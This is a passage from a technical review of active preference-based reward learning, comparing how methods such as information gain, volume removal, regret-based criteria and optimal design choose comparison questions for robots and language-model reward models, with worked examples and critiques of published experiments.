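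At $\delta=1$ the best evenly split question has a reward difference of about 1.3 in either direction, which makes each answer equally likely overall. Volume removal now penalizes near-identical options, but it also penalizes very clear comparisons such as question 2. This may explain why the extra answer option helped volume removal in the simulations without closing the gap.

Those simulations used the same four tasks as the strict comparison. Allowing the third answer, "about equal", reduced wrong answers under both criteria. Volume removal learned faster with it but stayed behind information gain in every task. The benefit came partly from the information in the "about equal" answers. When Bıyık and colleagues discarded them, learning slowed in the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks but hardly changed in the linear system.

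In another test, the program had to estimate $\delta$ along with the weights. Each simulated person had a $\delta$ between 0 and 2. Giving the program $\delta$ worked better, but offering three answers still beat offering two when it had to estimate $\delta$. This is evidence that the program can learn part of the choice model as it goes. However, all the simulated people followed the formulas, and the user studies offered only two answers, so these experiments do not show whether real people would use the third answer as the model predicts.

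### When very different options are hard to compare

Under the logistic model, a comparison never gets harder as the reward difference grows. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when two options are so different that they have little in common. They represent the person as an ideal point $w$ in a space of items and assume that the person prefers the nearer of two items $p$ and $q$. With squared distances $d_p$ and $d_q$, their confidence-aware model is

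$$P(p\text{ preferred}\mid w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_q-d_p}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_p^2+d_q^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ can be the logistic curve, and $\sigma_0$ sets the noise. The denominator grows with distance, so the person judges faraway items less accurately.

Suppose the person's ideal lies 1 unit from the midpoint between two items, on the line that joins them, and $\sigma_0=0.3$. If each item is 0.1 units from the midpoint, the person picks the nearer one 71 percent of the time. This probability rises to 97 percent when each item is 1 unit from the midpoint, and falls back to 71 percent at 10 units. A standard model with constant noise would predict that the person almost always picks the nearer item at 10 units.

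The model handles large differences sensibly but only partly solves the problem of small ones. The probability of a correct choice depends only on the ratio of the distances, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change it. In the earlier example of a robot reaching for a plate, someone whose ideal speed is exactly 5.1 metres per second would, under the model, choose correctly between 4.9 and 5.1 with 97 percent probability, the same as between 0 and 5.1. A real person can't see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1, and the parameter $\delta$ represents that limit directly.

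Nadagouda and colleagues' method, Info-Synth, uses the model to construct a question instead of searching a pool. It approximates the posterior by a Gaussian and puts the midpoint of the two items at its mean, which makes both answers equally likely. The items lie along the direction in which the posterior is widest, and a one-dimensional search finds the separation that makes the answer most certain for a given $w$. As the posterior shrinks, the items move closer together. If the program must use existing items, it filters the available pairs by how well they match this ideal and computes information gain only for the best matches.

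In synthetic tests with five trials of 100 questions, Info-Synth located the person more accurately than random questions and an older construction method. The older method, which was designed for a different response model, was nearly as good when noise was very low. On recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts, the filtered version predicted a user's preferences about as well as scoring the full pool did, in much less time. The main test used 1,874 comparisons from one user, and two other users gave similar results. Info-Synth also tuned three settings of a simulated wheeled robot and did best in every scenario, though scoring a pool sometimes came close.

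These results support the faster way of finding questions more than the new response model. No experiment compares learning under that model with learning under the standard one while keeping the rest of the method fixed. In the robot test, the simulated person answered according to a sigmoid of the tracking error, with no extra difficulty in comparing very different options.

### Choosing without answer probabilities

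A program can pick questions using only the features, without the choice model. It chooses the batch whose feature differences have the largest determinant and uses no information gain scores or $p(1-p)$ weights. The batch is then the same whether the person answers correctly 95 percent or 70 percent of the time.

However, such a program cannot use what it has already learned to choose its questions. In the earlier case, only (0.95, 0.3) and (0.95, −0.3) remain plausible. Suppose the usable feature differences are (4, 0) and (0, 4). The determinant is largest when half the questions use each difference. But both candidates predict the same answer to the first question with 98 percent probability, so half of the program's questions do not help it tell which candidate is right. A program that maximized information gain would ask only about the second feature.

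The determinant also makes assumptions about noise. Because it leaves out $p(1-p)$, it treats every answer as equally reliable and equally uncertain, so it favors large feature differences even when the answer is obvious. The program still needs a choice model to turn the answers into weights, and the first example suggests that a wrong reliability does the most harm at this step. A feature determinant therefore makes most sense for a first batch, before there are any answers to use. Later, the vote count of Xie and colleagues is a useful compromise, because it selects questions on which the candidates disagree without assigning probabilities to the answers.

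### Easy for whom?

The questions that information gain selects are easy for the modelled person, but not necessarily for a real one.

For someone with weights $w_1$ = (1, 1, 0), the feature differences (2.94, 0, 0) and (8.94, −6, 0) both give $w\cdot\psi=2.94$. Under the logistic model, the person chooses the better option with 95 percent probability in both cases. But in the first question one option is better on one feature and equal on the others, while in the second the person has to weigh a large gain on one feature against a large loss on another. Many people would find the second question harder, particularly if they notice only one of the features.

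The cost function that Bıyık and colleagues designed to favour interpretable questions doesn't distinguish between these two questions either. It subtracts the largest feature difference and adds back the second largest, a net reduction of 2.94 for both. They acknowledge that the accuracy of the human model limits their method, and they suggest learning a model for each user or giving the person's uncertainty more weight in the score.

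Their user studies provide evidence from outside the model, since real participants found these questions easier than the ones from volume removal. However, the studies included no random questions, so they do not show whether the questions were easier than average. The researchers also averaged the ratings over all questions and users, so the results do not show whether people found the questions with the lowest predicted uncertainty easiest.

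## Learning the reward weights or learning what to do

Volume removal, information gain and D-optimal design all score a question by how much its answer narrows down $w$. But a robot usually needs $w$ only to choose a behaviour, and many values of $w$ lead to the same choice.

The objection to these criteria assumes that the program will use the learned reward only to choose among the behaviours available to it. If two weight vectors rank all these behaviours in the same order, they lead to the same choice, so telling them apart has no practical value. Yet information gain counts a bit about this distinction the same as any other bit. If the program only ever carries out the best behaviour, the two vectors need to agree only on which behaviour comes first.

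The program does not always use questions on such distinctions, because no question can separate two weight vectors that predict the same answers to every possible question. It wastes questions when they reveal differences that do not affect the final choice, such as how a person ranks two bad behaviours that the robot would never carry out.

### An informative question that changes no decision

In the running example, suppose the robot has to choose between two behaviours, X and Y, and the features of X minus those of Y are (½, ½, ½). A person with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ or $w_3$ values X one unit more than Y, and a person with $w_4$ values Y one unit more than X. So $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead to the same best behaviour, but $w_3$ and $w_4$ lead to different ones.

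The regret of a choice is the reward the person loses because the robot did not pick the best behaviour. Before asking any questions, the robot picks X. That choice is wrong only under $w_4$, so the expected regret is 0.25.

| | Information gain | Expected regret after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Question 2 | 0.714 | 0.25 |
| Question 3 | 0.714 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0.562 | 0.05 |

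Question 2 ties for the highest information gain but cannot change what the robot does. Even if the person picks the second option, the probability of $w_4$ rises only to 0.475, so X remains the better choice. But if the person picks the second option in question 4, the probability of $w_4$ rises to 0.864 and the robot switches to Y.

A program that maximises information gain asks questions 2 and 3, which together lower the expected regret to 0.049. A program that asks question 4, and repeats it only if the person picks the second option, lowers the expected regret to 0.026 and asks 1.3 questions on average.

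### Scoring questions by the choice they lead to

The expected value of information measures this improvement directly:

$$\text{EVOI} \;=\; \sum_a p(a)\,\max_\xi \mathbb{E}[R(\xi)\mid a]\;-\;\max_\xi \mathbb{E}[R(\xi)]$$

The first term is the average reward of the best choice after hearing the answer, and the second is the reward of the best choice without it. In the example, the value is 0.20 for question 4 and zero for the others.

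Choosing questions greedily by expected regret has a weakness. Questions 2 and 3 each score zero, but together they lower the expected regret by 0.20. If question 4 were not in the pool, a greedy program would rank them level with question 1, which provides no information. Information gain avoids this problem because it gives a positive score to any question expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward weights, even if that question alone would not lower the expected regret.

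In 2010, Viappiani and Boutilier applied the expected value of information to choice questions for recommender systems. They showed that, if people answer without error, the best set of options to ask about is also the best set to recommend. This is because the program can replace each option with the best recommendation for the people who would choose it, and people who choose from the new set do at least as well on average.

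This suggests asking about behaviours the robot might carry out, but people may answer such questions wrongly. Under the logistic model, a person who compares X and Y directly makes the wrong choice 27 percent of the time. If the person picks Y, $w_4$ again has a probability of only 0.475, and the robot still does X. Question 4 exaggerates the same trade-off, so the answer is reliable enough to act on.

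Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a maximum regret criterion in 2020. As *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* describes it, the program looks for two weight vectors, $w^a$ and $w^b$, that are both probable and that would be costly to confuse. Let $\xi^a$ and $\xi^b$ be the best trajectories under each. Write $L_{ab}$ for the reward that a person with weights $w^a$ loses if the robot carries out $\xi^b$ instead of $\xi^a$, and $L_{ba}$ for the loss with the roles swapped. The program maximises

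$$P(w^a)\,P(w^b)\,\big(L_{ab}+L_{ba}\big)$$

and asks the person to compare $\xi^a$ with $\xi^b$. The method resembles the one by Katz and colleagues, but it measures disagreement by the reward at stake.

In the example, the pair $w_1$ and $w_2$ scores zero because X is best under both. Pairing $w_4$ with any other candidate scores 0.125, so the program asks about X and Y. One answer in favour of Y would not change the robot's choice, but two would. The criterion therefore finds the right trade-off but does not account for how often people misjudge it.

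Wilde and colleagues found that maximum regret identified the best trajectory faster than information gain did. However, maximum regret requires a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights. With 1,000 posterior samples, the program must solve up to 1,000 planning problems, and it has new ones to solve when it draws new samples after each answer.

### Treating similar reward functions as one

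*A Generalized Acquisition Function* offers a way around the planner. The designer supplies a function $f(w,w')$ that measures how similarly two reward functions behave. The program then picks the question after which two random draws from the posterior will be most alike on average:

$$\sum_a p(a)\;\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid a}\,f(w,w') \;=\; \sum_a \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(a\mid w)\,P(a\mid w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{p(a)}$$

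The right-hand side uses only samples from the current posterior, so the program doesn't need new samples for each possible answer. However, the calculation uses pairs of samples, so 1,000 samples and 500,000 candidate questions require about a trillion terms, compared with 500 million evaluations of the logistic curve for information gain.

Suppose $f$ is 1 if two reward functions have the same best behaviour and 0 otherwise. In the example, two draws agree with probability 0.625 before any questions. The probability stays at 0.625 after question 1, and rises to 0.726 after question 2 or 3 and to 0.911 after question 4. This score ranks question 4 first, and ranks questions 2 and 3 above question 1 because they make partial progress.

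If $f$ is 1 only when the two reward functions are identical, the score becomes the average of $\sum_i p(w_i)^2$, which Golovin and colleagues used as a fast approximation. Information gain fits the formula only if $f$ is the logarithm of the posterior probability of $w$, which is not a measure of similarity between two reward functions.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function* tests three versions of $f$. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a reference set of questions. The second, the EPIC distance, ignores changes to a reward that cannot affect which policy is best. The third turns each reward function into a probability distribution over reference trajectories and compares the distributions. The reference questions or trajectories can come from the environment where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a different environment.

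All the experiments involve such a transfer, and simulated people whose answers agree with their true reward about 95 percent of the time:

- In a synthetic task with 15 features, ten of the features follow a different distribution in the new environment.
- In a feeding task, the program learns where to hold a spoon from trajectories of one robot arm, and another arm uses the result. The reward is the negative distance to an unknown target, so it is not linear.
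- In a text task, the program learns a measure of writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applies it to a philosophy forum.

The new criteria outperformed information gain in all three tasks. But information gain had no access to the new environment, so the results combine the benefit of a better objective with the benefit of knowing where the reward will apply. The methods were also scored on the same similarity measures that the new criteria optimise, and no experiment reports the reward of the robot's final behaviour. In the text task, the criterion based on predicted answers eventually did better than the one based on trajectories, even on the measure that the trajectory criterion optimises.

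The paper extends the greedy guarantee to any $f$ for which the score is adaptive submodular, but it does not show that any of the three versions meets this condition.

#### Information about regret

The same problem arises when people give demonstrations instead of comparisons. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the program picks a starting state and the person shows what to do from there. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still use information gain, but they apply it to a set of labels. Each label records whether the robot's planned action in a state is at least as good as an alternative action, slightly worse or clearly worse. Their program asks for the demonstration that will give the most information about these labels.

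In a 10 by 10 grid where every run began in one of two cells, one version of this criterion weighted each state by how often the robot's policy would visit it. That version reached zero regret within 50 queries and did much better than information gain about the reward. Without the weighting, the two criteria did about equally well, so most of the benefit came from ignoring cells that the robot rarely entered. In an 8 by 8 grid where runs could begin anywhere, learning about regret and learning about the reward gave similar results on both measures.

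Bajgar and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of queries needed until the policy is probably close to optimal. It is the first such bound for active inverse reinforcement learning with imperfect demonstrators, but it is extremely loose. With 64 states, four actions, a rationality coefficient of 2, a discount rate of 0.9, and an allowed regret and failure probability of 0.1 each, the bound is about 2.4 trillion queries.

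An older criterion favours states where the person's action probabilities are most uncertain. In one of their small examples, it picks a state where the best action is already clear over one where it is not. In the state it picks, the first action is worth 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1. In the other, each action is worth 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.9.

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward would avoid this mistake. A person almost always takes the first action whether it is worth 5 or 7, so the answer provides only 0.00015 bits, compared with 0.085 bits in the second state. Under the choice model, people's answers hardly depend on many irrelevant distinctions, so questions about them already score low.

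### Comparisons whose winner is still unclear

D- and G-optimal designs come from estimation problems, where a narrower confidence interval is always better. Zhao and Jun point out that a reward model for language model responses mainly has to predict which response wins. For this purpose it matters whether the interval for $w\cdot\psi$ contains zero.

Suppose the interval for one comparison runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and the interval for another runs from −0.3 to 0.5. G-optimal design prioritizes the first comparison because its interval is wider. But that whole interval is above zero, so the winner is already known, while the second interval contains zero, so the winner of that comparison is still uncertain.

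Zhao and Jun therefore divide each comparison's uncertainty by its reward difference. If $\lambda$ gives the share of questions for each comparison and $H_\lambda$ is the resulting Fisher information matrix, their design solves

$$\min_\lambda\;\max_\psi\;\frac{\sqrt{\psi^\top H_\lambda^{-1}\psi}}{|w\cdot\psi|}$$

Since $w$ is unknown, the program works in rounds. In each round, it estimates $w$, drops the comparisons whose winner is clear, and computes a new design for the rest. The confidence bound holds only if the questions do not depend on earlier answers, so at the end the program asks the whole list again and fits the final model to the new answers.

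With high probability, this procedure predicts every winner correctly. Up to logarithmic factors, the leading term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of a lower bound that holds for any method. The constant is about 3 if no reward difference exceeds 3, and about 50 if none exceeds 6. But other terms can be far larger. With 100 comparisons and 15 features, the initial estimate alone would take more than 3 million labels, so the experiments used a practical version that began with 75 labels.

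The greedy version is simpler. It picks the comparison with the largest value of

$$\text{half-width of the interval} \;-\; |\hat w\cdot\psi|$$

In the example, the two scores are −0.5 and 0.3, so the program selects the second comparison as the next question. Zhao and Jun show how much the greedy rule can reduce the number of labels needed when there are $d$ separate weights and one comparison for each. If one weight is a small number $\varepsilon$ and the rest are 1, a G-optimal method needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, and the greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=15$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these come to 1,500 and 115, ignoring constants and logarithms.

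However, about 100 of those 115 labels go to the comparison that matters least to the person. A mistake on that comparison loses 0.1 units of reward, while a mistake on any other loses 1 unit. Counting every wrong prediction equally makes sense for a reward model that has to rank all responses, but minimizing that count is a different goal from keeping regret low.

The experiments cover prediction and choice. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless preference data, Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward on fixed features from a small language model, asking 50 questions at a time and averaging the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design started well and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later. This is consistent with the greedy score, which combines the criteria those two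 methods use.

In a second test, each learned reward was used to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the picks. The greedy rule beat every alternative on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was fairly small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. This test is closer to what a reward model is for, because misranking two poor responses doesn't change which response is picked.

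### Weighting errors by their effect on the policy

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) focuses on the language model that training produces. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to fit comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The goal is a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from the original model.

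Near the optimum, an error in the parameters costs little if it hardly changes the probabilities of the responses. Han and colleagues therefore choose the comparisons that minimise

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how precisely the comparisons determine each direction of the parameters, and $I$ measures how much the policy changes along it. If $I$ is the identity matrix, this becomes A-optimality without the weights $p(1-p)$.

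Suppose there are two parameters, and errors in the second matter one hundredth as much as errors in the first. If the first parameter gets a share $\lambda$ of the labels and the second gets the rest, the criterion is $1/\lambda+0.01/(1-\lambda)$. It is lowest, at 1.21, when the first parameter gets 91 percent of the labels. D-optimal design divides the labels equally, which gives 2.02, so it needs about 67 percent more labels for a policy of the same quality.

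Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the loss in policy quality is at most a constant times this trace divided by the number of labels. They also prove a lower bound of the same form on the loss averaged over a prior, which holds for any method of estimating the policy from those comparisons. The matrices depend on the unknown best parameters, so in practice the program uses the starting model's parameters instead. This works well if training changes the model only slightly.

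In synthetic tests, the practical design did almost as well as a design that used the true parameters and better than picking pairs uniformly. Picking the responses that the starting model was most likely to produce did poorly. In tests with real language models on film reviews, the design improved the trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting responses more often than those from a model trained on arbitrary pairs.

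All this supports choosing pairs deliberately, but none of the experiments includes a D-optimal design or any other design that ignores the policy, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the matrix $I$. The tests on Anthropic's data also used between 80,400 and 96,480 labels in the two reported cases, half or more of the available pairs, so they provide little evidence about performance with few labels.

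### Correcting the prior instead of the criterion

Information gain can also pick unhelpful questions when the program starts with a wrong prior over the reward weights. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug may keep it away from the laptop but ignore how close it comes to people. The program may then infer that distance to people is unimportant, and it has to use its first questions to correct this error.

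*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps information gain as the criterion but changes the prior. An earlier method identifies the features neglected in the demonstrations, and a language model flags those irrelevant to the task. The new prior keeps what was learned from the demonstrations about the other features, treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and holds the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. Choosing questions by information gain then targets the neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about their weights.

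In simulations with a robot arm, Merker and colleagues measured the average true reward of the 20 trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest. The new prior raised this average by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with information gain starting from the demonstrations. It also beat a method that kept the old prior but counted only information about the neglected weights, so correcting the prior helped beyond focusing the questions on those weights.

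Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, the new prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001), and the explanation made the questions easier to answer. But the participants worked towards a reward that the researchers had assigned, and the program received the correct list of neglected features.

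In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, the reward learned with explanations improved at first and then got worse. The simulated people considered only that feature, so their answers did not help the program balance it against the others. A program can therefore focus on the right feature and still learn the wrong trade-offs.

### Reusing the reward in a new environment

The main reply to the objection is that its first premise can fail, because a reward learned for one task may later be used for another. Suppose the robot in the running example later has to choose between two behaviours that differ only by one unit in the second feature. People with $w_1$ or $w_3$ want more of this feature, and people with $w_2$ or $w_4$ want less.

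| Questions already asked | Expected regret, first task | Expected regret, new task |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 2 and 3 (information gain) | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Question 4, repeated if the person picks the second option | 0.026 | 0.275 |

Focusing on the first task reduced the program's regret there by 0.023 units but increased it by 0.225 in the new task. The new task required the information that the program had skipped as irrelevant.

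Learning $w$ is therefore a sensible way to prepare when nobody knows what the robot will have to do later. If the designer does know, *A Generalized Acquisition Function* can include the new task in $f$ and avoid using questions on distinctions that will never matter. Learning $w$ is also limited preparation, because under any criterion the robot can learn weights only for features that vary among the available questions.

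Some research aims to learn the reward itself. Bajgar and colleagues mention studies that infer what motivates mice in a maze or what drivers prefer. In such studies, a program has good reason to ask about weights even if they would not change any robot's behaviour.

### What alignment leaves out

Alignment, the cosine between the learned and the true weights, measures knowledge of $w$ and so favours criteria designed to learn $w$. It can also misrepresent that knowledge. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.1) and the learned weights are (1, −0.1). Their alignment is 0.98, although the program has learned the opposite of what the person wants on the second feature. If the programmer changes the units so that this feature's values are ten times smaller, its weight in both vectors must become ten times larger to keep every behaviour's reward the same, and the alignment falls to 0.

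Alignment can also be low when the learned weights lead to the right behaviour. If speed and engine noise always take the same value, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an alignment of 0 but rank every behaviour identically. No question asked in that vehicle could reveal which weights are right, and no choice there depends on it, but a robot that moved to a quieter vehicle would need to know.

Regret avoids these problems because it compares behaviours, but it depends on which behaviours are available and on how well the planner works. A robot with the wrong weights can also have zero regret if those weights happen to favour the right option. Reporting regret over several environments, including some the program did not see while choosing its questions, would test both the immediate choice and whether learning $w$ helps in new environments.

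## Neural reward models and language models

The criteria covered so far need either samples from the posterior over the reward weights or a covariance matrix for those weights. Both are easy to compute with four features. But a small neural network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights, and their covariance matrix has about 29 million entries. For a network with two million weights, the matrix has four trillion entries, and a random walk would take far too long to reach all the plausible weights.

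The second form of information gain uses only the answer probabilities that each plausible network predicts, not the network's weights, and many different weights give the same probabilities. For example, reordering the 64 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change the predictions. The program therefore needs only a manageable set of networks that fit the answers so far and differ where those answers leave the reward uncertain. Several methods can approximate such a set, and in the experiments the choice of method often matters more than the choice of criterion.

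### Disagreement in an ensemble

The simplest way to get approximate samples from the posterior is to train several networks on the same answers, each from different random starting weights. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people about the pairs of video clips on which the networks' predictions varied most. The results were mixed, and in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

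*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes disagreement as the variance of the predicted preference label across the ensemble. A possible weakness of this measure is that, if each label records only which option a network rates as more likely to be preferred, the variance ignores how high that probability is. The table gives the probability that each of five networks assigns to the first option in two pairs of trajectories.

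| | Predicted probabilities | Variance of the votes | Variance of the probabilities | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical pair | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 bits |
| Clear pair | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.49 bits |

Counting votes wrongly favours the near-identical pair, as volume removal does. Using the variance of the probabilities avoids this. For pairwise questions, this variance is half the difference between the volume removal score and the part of that score due to the person's indecision.

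Researchers can also use an ensemble to estimate information gain, but each additional sample requires training another network. They often train only five, and with so few samples the estimate can be up to about 0.17 bits too low on average. Dropout takes less computation because it trains one network and creates different versions of it by switching off random units. Zhou and Biyik cite research that found that dropout approximates the posterior poorly.

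### A Gaussian on the last layer

The last layer of a neural reward model usually computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. If the program treats the earlier layers as fixed, the reward is linear in those features, and the Fisher information matrix gives a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over the last layer's weights. With 64 units in the last hidden layer, the matrix is 64 by 64, so computing D-optimality takes little computation. Shen and colleagues use this approximation to choose comparisons, then retrain all the layers on the new answers.

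Choosing the best subset of a large pool is still too slow to do exactly, so they use a shortcut. Suppose every comparison in the pool has a weight of 1. The program works out how fast the determinant would change if it changed the weight of one comparison slightly. This rate is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\psi^\top F^{-1}\psi$$

where $F$ is the information matrix of the whole pool. The program then takes the comparisons with the highest values.

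The shortcut accounts for overlap with the pool but not for overlap within the batch. Suppose the pool contains 60 comparisons with feature difference (1, 0) and 40 with (0, 1), all with $p=0.5$. Their values are then proportional to 1/60 and 1/40, so the ten comparisons with the highest values are all copies of (0, 1). This batch gives no information about the first weight, and its determinant is zero. Shen and colleagues also describe a random version, which draws comparisons with probabilities proportional to these values. Here it would draw each kind half the time, which is the D-optimal division. A real pool has few exact copies, so the problem will be milder, but the random version seems safer.

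The program also never asks about differences that the network has so far learned to ignore. If the network ignores politeness, for example, two responses that differ only in politeness have the same features in the last layer, so $\psi$ is zero and the program never chooses that pair, even if politeness matters a great deal to the person. Random selection would sometimes choose such a pair. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative features, and they suspect that it works because the embeddings of large language models are already close to linear features.

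#### Eight selection rules

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules on Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and sampled 20,000 candidate pairs. They then obtained labels for 125 to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a small network on the embeddings. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

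They gave each reward model two scores, one for how well it ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and one for the quality of the response it picked as the best of the 500.

D-optimality and a version that also counts the information from earlier rounds beat the other rules on both datasets, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues plot the learning curves but do not give the margins as numbers. D-optimality uses both the predicted probabilities and the feature differences. It did better than entropy sampling (another name for uncertainty sampling), which uses only the probabilities, and better than a feature determinant, which uses only the differences, so both kinds of information seem to contribute.

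BatchBALD also performed worse, which is more surprising because it targets joint information gain directly. Maximising information gain is equivalent to D-optimality for a Gaussian posterior, so the criterion is unlikely to explain the result. Shen and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian on the last layer is more stable than a full Bayesian treatment of the network, which also needs priors for the earlier layers. If so, the experiment compares approximations of the posterior as much as criteria.

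Smaller batches worked better for D-optimality, while the other rules showed no clear trend. One likely reason is that smaller batches allow more frequent retraining. Another could be that the shortcut doesn't detect overlap within a batch, which does less damage when batches are small. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so small batches are practical if labelers are available throughout.

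The main limitation is that an existing reward model provided all the labels. It applies the same standard to every pair, without the errors people make when they are tired or misread a response.

#### Answers to different prompts

Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. With 500 prompts and ten responses each, this raises the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to about 12.5 million. Learning became more efficient in most cases, and entropy sampling improved the most.

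A likely explanation is that entropy sampling favors pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5, and when both responses are to the same prompt, such pairs are often very similar. Responses to different prompts can have the same predicted reward and still differ in most of their features, so comparing them gives more information about the weights.

It is much less clear that people could compare responses to different prompts. Someone might have to say whether a recipe answers one prompt better than a piece of legal advice answers another. A reward model can always make this comparison because it gives every response a number. Shen and colleagues point out that the comparison makes sense only if people also judge all responses on a single scale, which is plausible when two prompts differ by one unimportant word but less so when they are unrelated. The experiment assumes this scale exists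 by using a reward model to provide the labels, so it does not test whether the gain would hold if people provided them.

### Filtering in a low-dimensional subspace

Zhou and Biyik let all the layers vary, but only along a few hundred directions. Networks have far more weights than they need, and earlier research suggests that good solutions exist within a much smaller space. The method has three steps:

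1. Train the network on eight labelled comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Find the 200 main directions in which the snapshots differ, and collect them as the columns of a matrix $D$.
3. Write the weights as $\theta=\theta_*+Dz$, where $\theta_*$ is the last snapshot, and track a Gaussian belief about the 200 numbers in $z$.

The covariance matrix now has 40,000 entries, however large the network is. Random directions also work and need no labelled data. In a test on one task, the directions from training did better in small subspaces, but random directions matched or outperformed them as the subspace grew.

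To update the belief, Zhou and Biyik use an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. It replaces the logistic curve with its tangent at the current mean $\mu$. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of A, let $h$ be the gradient of $p$ with respect to $z$, and let $y$ be 1 if the person picks A and 0 otherwise. With covariance $\Sigma$ and noise variance $v$, the update is

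$$k=\frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top\Sigma h+v},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+k\,(y-p),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-k\,h^\top\Sigma$$

Suppose only one direction matters, its variance is 0.07, and moving one unit along it changes the reward difference by 4. At $p=0.5$, the gradient $h$ is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Zhou and Biyik set $v$ to 0.07, so $k$ is 0.5. If the person picks A, the mean moves by 0.25, the predicted probability of A rises to 0.73 and the variance halves.

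Under the logistic model, the variance should fall by only about a fifth. An answer at even odds has a variance of 0.25, but the filter assumes 0.07, so it treats the answer as at least 3.6 times as informative as it is. Zhou and Biyik chose the noise settings by searching over many values, and the results were sensitive to the choice. When the assumed noise was too low, the reward model improved over the first few questions and then steadily got worse. A program learning from a new person could not run this search without extra labelled data.

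Even so, the belief was useful in practice. The program can draw any number of values of $z$, turn each into a complete network and compute information gain from the networks' predictions. It also updates from the latest answer alone, whereas the other methods in the study retrain on all the answers. A run with information gain took about 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for a method that samples the last layer's weights by a random walk. The filter was about five times faster than an ensemble.

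### Random questions as a rival

Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of approximating the posterior, each with random questions and with questions chosen by information gain. The 12 tasks involved simulated locomotion, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. After the eight initial comparisons, the program chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000. Simulated people got between 5 and 15 percent of the answers wrong.

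The score is the area under the learning curve, which tracks how probable the learned model makes the answers to 3,000 test questions. The table gives each method's distance from the best result, calculated by adding the rounded differences that Zhou and Biyik report. The p-values are for tests of whether information gain beats random questions.

| Approximation of the posterior | Random questions | Information gain | p-value |
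|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter | −0.01 | 0 | 0.077 |
| Random walk on the last layer | −0.04 | −0.01 | < 0.001 |
| Ensemble of five | −0.17 | −0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation of the whole network | −0.25 | −0.21 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | −0.23 | −0.25 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions by information gain helped the ensemble a lot, but the ensemble still scored lower than the subspace filter with random questions. Information gain improved the filter's score only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Zhou and Biyik conclude that information gain was only on par with random selection. With dropout, information gain did slightly worse than random questions on average.

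Zhou and Biyik got no better results when they replaced information gain with disagreement or predictive entropy. The two best approximations in the table did not beat the same approximations with randomly chosen questions. This agrees with the older evidence against uncertainty sampling. It also means that an ensemble can make active questioning look more valuable than it would be with a better learner.

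The results were most discouraging when Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with labels from crowd workers in an earlier project. No method learned to predict these labels well, and none of the five did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They attribute this to differences between the workers, because a Gaussian belief has a single peak and cannot represent two groups with opposite preferences. That is plausible, but the workers may also have made errors that the logistic model does not describe, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

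Human labels provide some contrary evidence. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule outperformed the methods it was compared with on Anthropic's data, but the reward was linear on fixed features, which makes the posterior much easier to approximate.

Information theory also limits how much a criterion can improve on random questions. A pairwise answer provides at most 1 bit, so if random comparisons provide 0.5 bits on average, even a perfect criterion can save only about half of the questions. Large savings are possible only when most comparisons in the pool provide almost no information, for example because one option is obviously better or the two are almost the same. When the program labels most of the pool anyway, as in the tests by Han and colleagues, choosing questions helps even less.

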